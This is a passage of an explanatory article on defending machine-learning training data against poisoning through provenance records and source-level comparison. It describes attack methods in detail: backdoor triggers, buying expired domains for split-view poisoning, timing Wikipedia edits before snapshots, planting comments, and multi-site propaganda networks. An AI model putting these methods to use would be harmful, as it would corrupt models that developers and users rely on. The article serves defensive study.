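# Data Provenance Analysis: Finding and Discarding Poisoned Sources of Training Data

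## What the defence is and what it assumes

In a data poisoning attack, an attacker plants or alters training examples so that the trained machine-learning model behaves as the attacker wants. Data provenance analysis is a defence in which the defender records where each example came from, groups the examples by source, compares the groups, and discards or limits the influence of those that look manipulated. A source is whatever supplied a set of examples, such as a person, company, website, account or device.

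NIST (2025), the US standards agency, considers such attacks difficult to mount in practice because the attacker needs some control over the training process, but it lists documented cases. Twitter users corrupted Microsoft's chatbot Tay within a day of its release in 2016. Spammers sent millions of e-mails to try to poison Gmail's spam filter. Someone submitted near-copies of one ransomware family to VirusTotal, a service that classifies malware, so that it would misclassify the family. All three systems kept learning from whatever the public submitted.

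Suppose a city wants to train a model to predict days of bad air. Twenty sensors stand near its factories, and each has sent 500 readings, one a day. Each reading gives the humidity and the concentrations of several chemicals, and is labelled "good" or "bad" according to the air quality across the city that day. The manager of one factory can reach three of the sensors. On clean days the manager releases a solvent beside them, so that the model will not learn to link the solvent with bad air. This example follows a case in *Detecting Poisoning Attacks on Machine Learning in IoT Environments*, by Baracaldo, Chen and colleagues, but the numbers here are invented.

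### What the attacker wants

Some attackers simply want the model to perform badly. A manager with that aim would feed the city scrambled readings until its forecasts were worthless. *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, 2008) describes a similar attack on SpamBayes, a popular spam filter. The attacker sends spam full of ordinary words, and the filter learns to treat those words as signs of spam. An attacker who controlled 1 percent of the training messages, and filled them with 90,000 common words from Usenet newsgroups, could make the filter misclassify 36 percent of legitimate mail. A campaign called Poison Fountain, described in *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems* (Landymore, 2026), has a similar purpose. It supplies website owners with faulty code to hide in their pages, where crawlers gathering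 training data will collect it. Such damage usually shows in ordinary performance figures, as NIST points out, though perhaps not until the model is in use.

A backdoor is harder to notice, because the planted behaviour appears only when a particular trigger is in the input. The manager might pair a humidity of exactly 41.7 percent with the label "good" in many false readings. The model would then forecast well on nearly every day, but it would forecast good air whenever the manager arranged for a humidity of 41.7 percent. In text, the trigger can be a word, a sentence or a writing style, according to the survey *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026). *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) stresses that the usual evaluations can miss a backdoor because the model behaves normally without the trigger.

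An attacker can poison a language model's training data at two stages. Pretraining is the model's first training, on a very large corpus that comes mostly from the web, so an attacker can poison it by publishing web pages. Fine-tuning is later training on smaller, chosen data, which outside contractors often help to write, so an attacker can poison it by infiltrating the contractors. Neither route needs much material. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) cites the finding that 250 poisoned documents are enough to plant a backdoor in pretraining, whatever the size of the model or the corpus.

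Other attackers want to change what a model tells every user about some subject, without a trigger. The solvent scheme is a small example. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024) reports that poisoned models consistently favoured the attacker's choice when comparing products or facts. In *Layer of Truth* (2025), Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka continued the pretraining of language models on plausible misinformation. At poisoning ratios of 50 to 100 percent, more than 55 percent of responses flipped from the true claim to the false one, while overall performance did not fall.

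The Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites that publish in enormous volume, appears to be trying this at scale. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) traces the network's English-language pages in Common Crawl, a public web archive from which many developers take training data. The archive held 37 of these pages in November 2024 and roughly 40,000 a year later. It is much less clear whether they have changed any model. The archive also holds nearly 10,000 pages from another Russian operation, and DFRLab could not get a large Meta model to reproduce any of them, though the same model completed an archived article by the Russian state outlet RT almost word for word. The audit *LLMs grooming or data voids?* put questions about Kremlin claims to four chatbots in April 2025 and found that 5 percent of 416 answers supported the disinformation. It attributed this more to a shortage of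 reliable coverage than to deliberate manipulation. But the chatbots could search the web, so the audit cannot isolate what they had learned in training.

### Why judge a source as a whole

An attacker usually controls only some of the sources. The share they control is called the corrupted fraction, written α. In the city, the attacker controls 3 of the 20 sources, so α = 0.15. This can differ greatly from the share of training examples the attacker controls.

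To use this fact, the defender needs each training example's provenance, which is the record of where the example came from and what has happened to it since. The record for a sensor reading might hold the sensor's serial number, firmware version and location, and the time of the reading. Any field the defender can use to group the data is a provenance feature, and all the examples that share one value of that feature form a segment. If the city groups by serial number, the 500 readings from sensor 7 are one segment.

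A solvent reading on a clean day doesn't prove tampering, since a passing lorry or a change in the wind can cause one. Suppose this happens in 2 percent of honest readings, or about 10 in a segment of 500. The manager then adds 40 more such days at each of the three sensors, bringing the count in each of those segments to about 50. Each planted reading looks just like an honest one, but together they are easy to detect. If readings are independent, the count in an honest segment has a standard deviation of √(500 × 0.02 × 0.98), or about 3.1, so a count of 50 is nearly 13 standard deviations above the expected 10. Baracaldo, Chen and colleagues (2017) built the filter in *Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Machine Learning Models* on this reasoning. They look for a grouping in which the examples in a segment are likely to be poisoned together or clean together.

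Many filters instead test each example separately. The city's data contain 320 readings with solvent on a clean day, 120 of which the manager planted. Such a filter cannot tell the planted readings from the honest ones, so it must keep all 320 or discard 200 honest readings with the rest. *SAGE* (2026), which proposes a filter for single examples, notes that methods using only statistics or clustering tend to discard large volumes of clean data in this way, and *Phantom Transfer* (2026) describes poisoning that can survive data filtering. Screening single examples does work when each bad example does visible harm by itself. Nelson and colleagues tested e-mails one at a time and caught every message stuffed with dictionary words without flagging any innocent ones, but each of those messages was extreme. NIST reports a deeper difficulty from the research literature, which is that nobody can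 distinguish a backdoor from a natural feature of the data without some further assumption about the attack. One such assumption is that the attacker holds only some of the sources, and provenance records let the defender use it.

### Record, divide, test, decide, trace

The defence has five steps. First, the city records the provenance of every reading as it arrives. It then divides the readings into segments that share a feature. The choice of feature matters because poisoned readings will cluster by location if a manager tampers with nearby sensors, but by firmware version if a hacker exploits a software flaw.

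Next the city tests each segment. It may own a trusted set, a small body of data known to be clean that serves as a yardstick: 300 readings, say, that an inspector took by hand. In a leave-one-source-out test the city trains one model with the segment from sensor 7 and another without it, and compares the two. If the model does better on the trusted set without sensor 7, the sensor is suspect. Another way is to measure the discrepancy between the segment and the trusted set. This is the largest gap, over a chosen class of models H, between a model's average error on one data set and its average error on the other:

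disc(A, B) = max over h in H of | err_A(h) − err_B(h) |

Suppose H includes the rule "solvent means bad air", which is wrong only on clean days with solvent. The rule errs on 2 percent of the trusted readings and 10 percent of those from sensor 7, so the discrepancy is at least 8 percentage points. Either test is only as reliable as the trusted data it uses for comparison. *SAGE* describes an existing detector that relies on 100 supposedly clean images and does worse than a random baseline when just one of them is poisoned.

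The city can then discard a flagged sensor's segment, give it less weight in training, or keep it apart from the rest. If the city removes a clean source that the test wrongly flagged, it loses good data, which is called a false discard. If the finished model still shows a fault, engineers trace the fault back to the readings that caused it, and from those to a sensor. NIST calls this poison forensics and treats it as a further layer of defence for when the earlier ones fail.

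### Four assumptions

The defence assumes that the provenance records are accurate, that the poison is concentrated in certain sources, that its effect shows up in whatever the defender measures, and that honest sources resemble one another.

Baracaldo and colleagues assume a system that prevents anyone from forging provenance records. The attacker may alter the readings and even their labels, but not their stated origin. If the manager could mark readings from sensor 7 as coming from sensor 12, the comparison would identify the wrong device as the poisoned source. They argue that less formal records are sometimes enough. Tweets from a stolen Twitter account, for example, still come from that account. But an accurate record can fail to show that many apparent sources are really one. According to the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via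 chatbots*, the Pravda network comprises about 150 "seemingly independent" websites, which published over 3.6 million articles in 2024. Every domain name in the record would be correct, but a defender who grouped the articles by domain would count 150 sources instead of one.

Poison is assumed to be concentrated mostly because reaching more sources takes more resources. To reach the other 17 sensors, an attacker would have to get into other people's factories. The Pravda pages also fit the assumption, since they sit on domains that a developer can identify and drop. But Graf and colleagues studied an attack that does not fit it at all, in which automated tools post comments on other people's websites. They found comments on 3.4 percent of 181,857 crawled pages. In simulation, 71.9 percent of planted comments survived text extraction, and 5.5 percent of those survived the filters that developers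 commonly apply. Together, these rates mean that a planted comment would get through on about 0.13 percent of pages. To land 250 poisoned documents, an attacker would have to try somewhere between 100,000 and a million pages, which is within reach of automated commenting. If the data were then grouped by website, many honest segments would each contain a trace of poison, and none would stand out. The defence also assumes that poisoned sources are a minority, because as α grows, the honest sources become the ones that look odd.

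Whether the effect shows depends on the attacker's goal. Accuracy on a trusted set is a fair measure of an attack meant to lower accuracy but a poor measure of a backdoor. If no trusted reading has a humidity of 41.7 percent, the models with and without sensor 7 may score the same. In 2008, Nelson and colleagues found that the test that caught every dictionary message failed against spam written to block one particular future email, such as a rival's bid for a contract, because that email was not in the data they measured. For much the same reason, a general benchmark would miss the false beliefs that Churina and colleagues induced.

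The assumption that honest sources resemble one another is probably the easiest to overlook. If one of the city's honest sensors stood next to a paint shop, it too would report solvent on 50 clean days. Comparing segments can show that a source is different, but not that it is poisoned. In language data, the odd sources are often the ones worth keeping. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, warn that aggressive filtering can remove minority dialects and specialised technical text. Baracaldo and colleagues offer a partial remedy in their air-quality paper. They first measure how much a model's performance changes when they remove segments known to be honest, then use that to set the threshold for suspicion. This helps to the extent that the known honest data includes something like the paint shop sensor. However,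 a threshold low enough to catch subtle poison will also flag more honest but unusual sources.

### From spam filters to web crawls

NIST dates the first known poisoning attack to 2006, against a system that generated detection rules for computer worms. Two years later, Nelson and colleagues proposed Reject On Negative Impact, which trains a spam filter with and without a single e-mail and rejects the e-mail if it makes the filter worse. In 2017, Baracaldo and colleagues at IBM applied the same comparison to whole segments of data grouped by source, in what they believed was the first filter to use provenance. They tested it on simulated networks of about a dozen devices. Pretraining data for language models is far larger. According to DFRLab, each monthly release of Common Crawl holds roughly 2 billion items, and the archive supplies 97 percent of the documents available to Dolma 3, an open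 pretraining corpus that Graf and colleagues examined. The comparison requires retraining the model for each source, which is feasible for a small classifier with a dozen sensors but not for a large language model trained on every website in a crawl.

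## Getting provenance records that can be relied on

Before comparing sources, a defender needs every training example to have a label that identifies whoever could have tampered with it and that lasts until training starts. Baracaldo and colleagues assumed that such labels existed and that nobody could forge them. Most training data come with weaker records, which somebody wrote for another purpose, such as billing, copyright or finding the file again.

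The table lists the usual kinds. A dataset card is the description that accompanies a dataset on a hosting site such as Hugging Face. An annotator is someone paid to write or label examples, often through a vendor.

| Record | Who writes it | Who can forge it | How an error shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Device identifier | The device, or the server that receives its data | Anyone who can send data to that server, unless the device signs what it sends | One serial number reports from two places, or sends more data than the device could produce |
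| User account | The platform, when someone logs in | The platform's staff; a thief with the password can post under a genuine account | A sudden change in behaviour, or many accounts that open at once and act alike |
| Web address and crawl date | The crawler | The crawler's operator; whoever controls the page can change its content without changing the address | A second download differs from the first, or the domain has a new owner |
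| Dataset card | Whoever uploads the dataset | The uploader, and anyone who uploads a copy | The card disagrees with the original paper or with the sources it names |
| Vendor or annotator identifier | The vendor or the labelling platform | The vendor; annotators can also share a login | Impossible working hours, or identical answers from supposedly different people |
| Cryptographic signature | Whoever holds the private key | Anyone who steals the key, or gets a false one certified | Verification fails if the content has changed; a stolen key leaves no trace in the signature |

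An attacker often does not need to forge provenance records, because accurate records can still mislead the defender about who produced the data. If someone buys a lapsed web domain and publishes there, the crawler will record the address correctly. Similarly, when a vendor quietly subcontracts its work, the records correctly name the vendor even though strangers wrote the examples. Recording several fields, such as the address, the date and the domain's registered owner, helps reveal a change of owner even when the address stays the same.

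### How a signed record works

A signature relies on a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length. With SHA-256, a widely used standard, the string is 256 bits long. Changing one character of the file produces a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same string.

Suppose that each of the city's air sensors holds a private key, a secret number that never leaves the device, and that the city holds the matching public keys. A reading from sensor 7 then goes through four steps.

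1. The sensor puts the reading, its own serial number, the time and a running count into one record, and computes the record's hash.
2. It signs the hash with its private key, and sends the record and the signature to the city.
3. Before training, the city computes the hash again from its stored copy of the record, and uses sensor 7's public key to check that the signature matches.
4. If it doesn't match, the city leaves the reading out and investigates.

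Altering the solvent concentration in the city's database would make the third step fail. So would relabeling a reading from sensor 7 as coming from sensor 12, unless the forger had sensor 12's private key. The running count is needed because deleting readings can leave a gap in the numbering but doesn't affect the signatures on the readings that remain.

*Preventing Machine Learning Poisoning Attacks Using Authentication and Provenance* (Stokes, England and Kane, 2021) applies the same idea to whole datasets. In its system, VAMP, the creator of a dataset writes and signs a manifest that describes the dataset and lists the hashes of its data and labels. Whoever trains a model on the dataset checks the signature, recomputes the hashes and trains only if they match. The trainer then signs a manifest for the finished model, so that later users can trace it back to the dataset. VAMP can hash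 a large dataset in fixed-length chunks, which speeds up checking and narrows down where a change occurred. Adding a manifest to many existing datasets would break the code that reads them, so their creators have to keep it in a separate file or on a web service.

A valid signature shows that whoever held the key signed exactly this content and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the content was produced honestly. Without touching the data, the factory manager releases solvent beside a sensor, which measures it correctly and signs the result, so all 120 planted readings would pass the check. The title of the paper by Stokes and colleagues is therefore too strong. VAMP prevents tampering between the creator of a dataset and its user, but it doesn't help if the creator is the attacker or has collected poison from somebody else. It also assumes that the computers, the software tools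 and the certificate authorities (organisations that vouch for which key belongs to whom) are secure.

*AI Data Security* (2025), guidance that the US National Security Agency wrote with five other agencies, gives a similar caution about content credentials, which are signed metadata attached to a media file. They help establish where a file came from, but not whether its content is true. This is less of a drawback for provenance analysis than it sounds, because the analysis finds a dishonest source by comparing sources and needs the signatures only to make sure that the source labels are right.

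### Pages that change after someone lists them

Almost nobody signs web pages, so developers rely on a page's address and date instead. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways to exploit this.

Many image datasets are lists of web addresses and captions. Users download the images themselves, because storing and sharing copies would cost too much or raise privacy and copyright problems. A user may therefore receive a different image from the one the list's compiler saw. An attacker can arrange this by buying an expired domain that appears in the list, an attack Carlini and colleagues call split-view poisoning.

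"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical" estimated that an attacker could control at least 0.01 percent of each large dataset it priced for no more than $60 a year. In LAION-400M, a list of about 408 million images, 0.71 percent of the images were on expired domains, and $1,000 would have bought enough of those domains to control at least 0.05 percent of the dataset, or roughly 200,000 images. Even a new dataset was vulnerable. COYO-700M took nearly a year to compile, and on the day of its release an attacker could have bought control of 0.1 percent of its images for under $1,000.

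Far fewer images than that can do damage. In a simulation on their own machines, Carlini and colleagues replaced 1,000 images in LAION-400M (0.00025 percent of the dataset) and left the captions unchanged. The resulting model misclassified a chosen image as the attacker wished 60 percent of the time. They also bought six expired domains for each of ten datasets and logged the requests, which revealed more than 800 downloads that a real attacker could have poisoned. They checked two of the datasets for signs that somebody had already carried out such an attack and found none.

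Carlini and colleagues propose publishing a SHA-256 hash of each image beside its address. The user's software then discards any downloaded image whose hash doesn't match. The maintainers of six datasets adopted this method, and Carlini and colleagues added an optional hash check to img2dataset, the tool that made about three quarters of the requests they had logged.

The hash check also discards many harmless images, because they change too. Conceptual Captions 3M listed 3.3 million images in 2018. In 2023, 2.9 million of them were still online, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. The other 1.8 million had changed in some way, and re-encoding or resizing is enough to break a match. Enforcing the check would therefore discard 62 percent of the images still online, presumably almost all of them harmless. Perceptual hashes, which stay the same when an image changes only slightly,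 would save most of these. But an attacker can craft a poisoned image to match a perceptual hash, so perceptual hashes offer little protection.

Hashes also help only if someone checks them. Two older face datasets, PubFig and FaceScrub, already came with hashes when Carlini and colleagues began their study. For each dataset, they examined the six most popular download scripts, and only one of the six checked the hashes.

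Split-view poisoning is fairly easy to handle with provenance analysis, because the poisoned data comes from domains the attacker bought. Grouping data by domain would keep the poison together, as long as the defender treats a change of owner as the start of a new source. Otherwise, clean data from the previous owner dilutes the evidence of poisoning.

The second attack is harder to separate out. Anyone can edit Wikipedia, and volunteers undo most vandalism quickly. But developers train on snapshots. Wikipedia takes snapshots of its English edition on the 1st and 20th of each month, working through the articles in a fixed order. Carlini and colleagues could usually predict to within about half an hour when the snapshot would reach a given article. If an attacker edits the article just before then, the edit stays in the snapshot even if a volunteer soon removes it from the live page. The researchers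 made no edits themselves, but estimated from past edits that an attacker could poison 6.5 percent of English Wikipedia's articles. Estimates for other languages ranged from 0.95 to 25.3 percent, with a median of 8.2 percent. These estimates ignore limits on how fast one user can edit and blocks on abusive users, so a real attacker would poison fewer articles.

Wikipedia could snapshot its articles in random order over 24 hours, which by one estimate would protect 89.5 percent of them from a randomly timed edit. Or it could hold each snapshot back for a day and apply corrections from trusted moderators. Waiting a day instead of five minutes would raise the share of bad edits that moderators catch from 50 to 90 percent.

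Neither a web address nor a hash would expose this attack. The address is correct, and a hash of the snapshot would match because the poison was already there when Wikipedia took the snapshot. Grouping by website would put the attacker in the same segment as every honest Wikipedia editor, and readers' comments on other people's sites raise the same problem. Wikipedia keeps a public history of its edits, so a developer can record a finer label than the website. Common Crawl is harder to check because, as Carlini and colleagues point out, nobody holds a trusted earlier copy of the web to compare it with. A hash taken at the time of the crawl would therefore match whatever the page held that day, poisoned or not.

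### Missing and mistaken documentation

Developers who fine-tune language models usually download at least some datasets that others have assembled, and the dataset card may then be the only record of where the data came from. The Data Provenance Initiative, a group of machine-learning and legal experts, has measured how good these cards are, mainly by looking at licences.

*The Data Provenance Initiative* (Mahari, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports a first audit of 1,858 text datasets in 44 popular collections. The entries on GitHub, Hugging Face and Papers with Code gave no licence for between 69 and 72 percent of the datasets. Tracing each dataset back by hand reduced this to about 30 percent. Where the sites did give a licence, it was often wrong. GitHub's entry was more permissive than the true licence for 29 percent of the datasets, Hugging Face's for 27 percent and Papers with Code's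 for 16 percent. The auditors think contributors mistook the licence on a project's code for the licence on its data.

A later and larger audit, *Bridging the Data Provenance Gap Across Text, Speech, and Video* (Longpre, Singh and colleagues, 2024), examined 3,916 datasets and found that more than 55 percent of their content came from sources whose restrictions conflicted with the dataset's licence.

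These percentages cover licences, so they don't measure how often the stated origin is wrong. They do show how carelessly people fill in the cards, and how much information is lost each time someone repackages a dataset. The evidence on origins is less numerical. Mahari and colleagues report that the original sources are often lost after a few rounds of compilation, and their volunteers had to read about 500 papers to recover them. Seven percent of the datasets drew on scraped web pages that their creators had not disclosed. Longpre and colleagues found a similar gap in data written by language models. The most common generator, behind 15 percent of the synthetic datasets, was "ChatGPT, version unspecified". If one version of ChatGPT turned out to have a fault, nobody could use that label to find the examples that version wrote.

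### How copying and rewriting erase the origin

In *RLVR Datasets and Where to Find Them*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied datasets of problems with checkable answers, mostly mathematical, which developers use to train models to reason. Such datasets have multiplied since 2025, and many are filtered, rewritten or merged versions of earlier ones. The team traced 1,450,827 problems back to where they were first collected and found that more than 99.7 percent came from 20 original sources.

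The researchers first hashed the text of every problem and looked for the earliest dataset with the same hash. This fails if anyone has reworded the problem. For example, the makers of one influential dataset, Eurus-2-RL-Data, turned multiple-choice questions into open-ended ones, which many later datasets copied. For the unmatched problems, the researchers used a language model to find older ones with similar meaning and checked the candidate matches by hand. When too many problems were still unmatched, they guessed from the format which dataset might be missing from their pool, added it, and repeated the process.

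A defender who treated each dataset's name as its source would be misled. Suppose an attacker had poisoned one of the 20 original collections, and ten later datasets had copied from it. All ten would show the same peculiarity, so none would look odd beside the others. Grouping examples by original source would put the poisoned ones back together, but tracing examples to their source takes a lot of work and depends on the originals being public.

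Sometimes missing provenance can't be reconstructed, however much work is done. *Generation Provenance Before Behavior Attribution* (2026), a study of synthetic speech, explains why. A speech generator could have produced the same recording from source A or source B, with the same manifest, training run and later model behaviour in either case. If nobody recorded which source the generator used, any later attribution method receives the same input in both cases and must give the same answer, so it will be wrong in one of them. Huang and colleagues avoided this problem because, besides the stored record, they had the upstream datasets, whose wording survived in the copies. A generated recording, however, may contain nothing that identifies a single source.

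*Tracing the Data Trail*, a survey from January 2026, warns that synthetic datasets can carry over biases and proprietary content from the generating model's training data. Poison can carry over in the same way. A provenance record that names the generator as the source is then accurate, but it groups together every source the generator learned from.

### Keeping labels through the pipeline

Even a good label can be lost inside the developer's own systems. Before a language model is trained, software cuts each text into tokens, the short units that the model reads, and packs the tokens of many documents into large binary files. Xue (2026) observes in *OriginBlame* that by then the link between a piece of training data and the person who wrote it has usually been lost. Common data management tools don't help, because they track only whole files or datasets.

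Xue's system, OriginBlame, records where training data came from as the pipeline processes it. Whenever the pipeline writes out a record, the system stores the record's hash with its source documents and their authors. During packing, it also stores how many tokens each document contributed, in order. If the first three documents contribute 300, 500 and 200 tokens, the second occupies positions 301 to 800, so the system can locate it without storing any text.

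Xue built this for authors who withdraw their work, but a defender who wants to test or drop a source has to make the same query. In a trial on 219,555 Wikipedia pages, deleting at the level of the dataset removed up to 101 times as much text as necessary. With labels on each record, the figure fell to 1.3 times. The tracking slowed processing by 1.3 to 4 percent with one standard set of tools and by 2.1 to 19 percent with another. That seems a modest slowdown for labels that a defender can use directly. But the system only passes on what the source already provides. It suits Wikipedia, which keeps edit histories, and code repositories, where every change has a named author. An ordinary web page may provide nothing except its domain.

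OriginBlame also depends on trusting whoever runs the pipeline. *Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025) describes a system for cases where that trust is missing, such as when a company rents another firm's computers to train its model. Atlas hashes every file that enters or leaves each stage. Each stage runs in a trusted execution environment, a part of the hardware that is isolated from the rest of the machine and can sign a statement of what it is running. When the stage ends, Atlas signs a record of the inputs, operations and outputs. Each record includes the hashes of the records for its inputs, so an auditor can trace the finished model back to the data. The records go into an append-only log built as a Merkle tree, a structure of hashes of hashes in which changing any old entry changes the hash at the top.

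In preliminary tests on two language models, Atlas added less than 8 percent to the time or computation needed for fine-tuning. Spoczynski and colleagues acknowledge that the graphics chips used for most training don't yet fully support this kind of signed statement. A more basic limit for a defender is that Atlas treats a training dataset as a single object, so it can show that nobody swapped the dataset but doesn't label the examples inside. A developer could address this by keeping each supplier's data in a separate file with its own hash and history. The records still wouldn't cover anything that happened before the first recorded stage.

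*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that is meant to let outsiders check, without seeing the data, how a developer trained a model. The developer first publishes a commitment, a short string of hashes that fixes the list of data sources, their licences, the preprocessing and any quotas on what training may use. After training, the developer supplies a zero-knowledge proof that the released model came from a public starting model, by the declared procedure, using the committed data. A checker can verify such a proof without learning the computation's private inputs.

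Checking the proof takes less than 200 milliseconds, but producing it takes between 16.8 and 31.2 seconds for each training step, even though the method covers only fine-tuning that adjusts a small set of added parameters. A run of 1,000 steps would need about 5 to 9 hours of proving if the proofs were produced one after another. The model also becomes slightly worse at predicting text. Its perplexity, the standard measure of that error, rises by 2 to 3 percent.

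Verifiable fine-tuning is mostly useful to a developer's customers. If the developer promises to train without a suspect vendor's data, the proof can show that training used only the committed data. But the commitment records the source labels as the developer wrote them, so the proof would pass even if those labels were false. The developer's own team, which already has the data, would gain more from labels like Xue's.

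### Official guidance and disclosure rules

Government guidance from NSA and its partners now recommends much of this, including a signed provenance database kept as an append-only ledger so that nobody can alter the history unnoticed. The creator should sign the original data, and anyone who revises the data should sign the revision. If an engineer permanently crops or resizes an image, the engineer should record the new version as a separate entry and note the change. An organisation that did all this would have dependable labels for everything that happened after the data arrived. For earlier events, the guidance suggests asking suppliers to certify that their data contain no known compromised material, so the defender still relies on the supplier's word.

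Later guidance deals more with suppliers. In March 2026, agencies from seven countries, including the United States, Britain and Japan, co-signed a revised version of Australian guidance on AI supply chains, which New Zealand's cyber security centre published as *Artificial intelligence and machine learning: Supply chain risks and mitigations*. According to MLex's *Seven national cybersecurity agencies revise Australian AI supply-chain risk guidelines* (2026), the revision added advice to quarantine and test data before fully adopting it. Quarantine suits provenance analysis because the label on a delivery is certain while it is kept separate, and the defender can compare it with earlier deliveries before anyone mixes them. The Atlantic Council's *Securing AI Data Supply Chain* (2025) also urges organisations to "Know Your Supplier". This matters most for vendor identifiers, since the name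 on the invoice may not identify who wrote the examples.

Technical standards for signed provenance already exist, although they were designed for other uses. Spoczynski and colleagues describe several. C2PA began as a response to faked images and defines signed statements about where a media file came from and how people have edited it. SLSA and in-toto record how software was built and by whom, and Sigstore keeps a public log of signatures. C2PA comes closest to what a defender needs because it can label individual photos and videos. The label helps only if the creator attached one and the crawler kept it, and a crawler that saves only the pixels will lose it. Tools for using C2PA with machine-learning models were also poor in 2025, and the Atlas team had to write its own.

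The European Union's AI Act requires companies that offer general-purpose models to publish a summary of the content they trained on. The European Commission's template, issued in July 2025, asks them to name their main public datasets and list the top 10 percent of the web domains they scraped, ranked by amount of content, with a lower threshold for small companies. The summary lets outsiders see which large sites a model depends on, but it doesn't label individual examples with their source. It also omits smaller domains, where an attacker who needs only 250 documents could easily place them all.

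## Choosing how to divide the data into sources

The defender has to decide which provenance feature to group the data by. The choice should follow the route an attacker would use to insert poisoned data. A good feature puts everything that one attacker could reach into a few segments and leaves most of the legitimate data in others. The defender rarely knows the route in advance, so in practice they list the plausible routes and find a feature for each.

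| How the attacker gets in | Feature that keeps the poison together | Feature that hides it |
|---|---|---|
| Buys an expired web domain | Domain, split at the change of owner | Domain without dates, which mixes in the old owner's pages |
| Comments on other people's pages | Part of the page (article or comments) | Domain |
| Runs many websites | Operator | Domain |
| Edits Wikipedia just before a snapshot | Editor's account and time of edit | Website |
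| Gets hired by a data vendor | Annotator | Vendor, if it employs many honest annotators |
| Poisons a collection that others copy | Original collection | Name of the downloaded dataset |

For web text, the domain is the obvious choice. Every crawl record contains it, and researchers already organise their statistics around it. Hagar and Bandy's *Practical Datasets for Analyzing LLM Corpora Derived from Common Crawl*, for example, gives domain-level figures for 96 snapshots. Dividing by domain works well against an attacker who owns a single site. It is too coarse to isolate comments that an attacker scatters over other people's sites, and too fine to group the sites of an attacker who runs many.

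### Poison scattered over honest sites

Reader comments are the best-studied case of scattered poison. Graf and colleagues used an analysis they call HALFLIFE to estimate that planted comments would reach the training data from about 0.13 percent of pages. The analysis multiplies the share of pages that have comments by the chance that a comment survives text extraction and the chance that its page then survives filtering. To measure those two chances without posting anything on live sites, the researchers added their own comments to saved copies of pages and ran them through the tools that produced Dolma 3. Most of the loss happens in filtering. Simple rules about features such as length and repetition passed 28.8 percent of the pages, a check for English passed 40.4 percent of those, and a quality classifier passed 47.1 percent of the pages that remained, leaving 5.5 percent of all the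 pages. These filters accept or reject whole pages, so one added comment makes little difference. Pages with their original comments survived at a similar rate, 7.2 percent.

The result, 0.13 percent of pages, is about twice Wikipedia's share of the documents in Dolma 3, which is 0.067 percent. But it is an upper bound, since it assumes an attacker who comments on every page that has comments. In a separate count of 372,883 such pages, Graf and colleagues found that 84,429, or 23 percent, accepted comments without an account. An attacker limited to those pages could reach about 0.03 percent of the crawl, less than half of Wikipedia's share. That would still be plenty for a backdoor if 250 documents are enough, since placing 250 would take roughly 820,000 attempts on randomly chosen pages, up from 190,000.

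Some content that outsiders can put on a page, such as advertising, doesn't need its own segment. Graf and colleagues also examined more than a million advertising slots on 330,567 pages and found no text advertisements in the saved copies. Advertisements load only when a browser runs the page's scripts, which Common Crawl's crawler doesn't do.

The researchers tested what the comments might do to a model by training models of five sizes on web text containing invented endorsements, such as claims that Citroën makes better cars than Renault. They measured how often each model gave a higher probability to a sentence favouring the attacker's choice than to the same sentence with the names swapped. The table shows the increase over a clean model, in percentage points, when the poison made up 0.1 percent of the training tokens.

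| Model size (parameters) | After pretraining | After fine-tuning on clean data |
|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 18.6 | 7.4 |
| 150 million | 20.1 | 5.6 |
| 260 million | 19.6 | 4.9 |
| 709 million | 20.7 | 0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | 19.0 | 2.6 |

Pretraining left about the same bias in every model, but fine-tuning removed most of it, especially in the larger models. The smallest model kept 40 percent of the bias, while the two largest kept less than 15 percent. Even with a hundred times less poison, the largest model still shifted by 11.2 points before fine-tuning and 2.3 points after.

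Comments could supply amounts in this range. The planted ones averaged 37.5 words, or about 50 tokens. If a typical page has 1,000 tokens, comments on 0.13 percent of pages would make up about 0.007 percent of all tokens, which is above the experiment's lowest rate of 0.001 percent. Commercial models are far larger than 1.3 billion parameters, so the trend in the table is mildly reassuring, at least about attacks that promote a brand. The experiment didn't include backdoors, which may not fade in the same way.

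Grouping by page region, unlike grouping by domain, would isolate this text. If the extraction software labels each passage as article or comment, the defender can gather the comments from every site and examine them separately. Graf and colleagues suggest either filtering comments separately or stripping them out before extraction. Stripping them out is simpler, but on a question-and-answer site it would remove most of the useful text, which readers contribute. They also suggest giving less weight to pages where anyone can post, and comparing successive crawls of the same page to find comments added in between.

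The developer has to attach the region label before the text is rewritten. Some developers use a language model to rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training. When Graf and colleagues tried this on poisoned pages, 65.3 percent of the documents kept a planted claim, though only 6.7 percent kept a trigger string. Rewriting therefore gives some protection against backdoors with odd-looking triggers. But it also blends any surviving claim into the article around it, so nobody can tell afterward which sentence came from an outsider.

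### One operator behind many sites

The Pravda network, the group of pro-Kremlin websites whose pages DFRLab found in Common Crawl, has the opposite structure. The number of sources it contains depends on what one counts as a source. *Portal Kombat* (2024), by VIGINUM, the French agency that monitors foreign interference online, tied 193 sites to the same infrastructure. DFRLab's *Russia’s so-called “Pravda” network expands worldwide* (2025) reports that by early 2025 the operators had gathered much of the network under a single domain with 140 subdomains. *Introducing our new Pravda network dataset* (Nelly P., 2026) counts 88 websites in 47 languages, with 15,046,455 articles by 28 October 2026 and about 18,000 more each day.

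Grouping by full hostname would therefore give a defender scores of sources, far more than grouping by registered domain would. Neither level is right for every site. On a blogging service such as Blogger, each subdomain belongs to a different customer, so grouping by registered domain would treat thousands of unrelated customers as one source.

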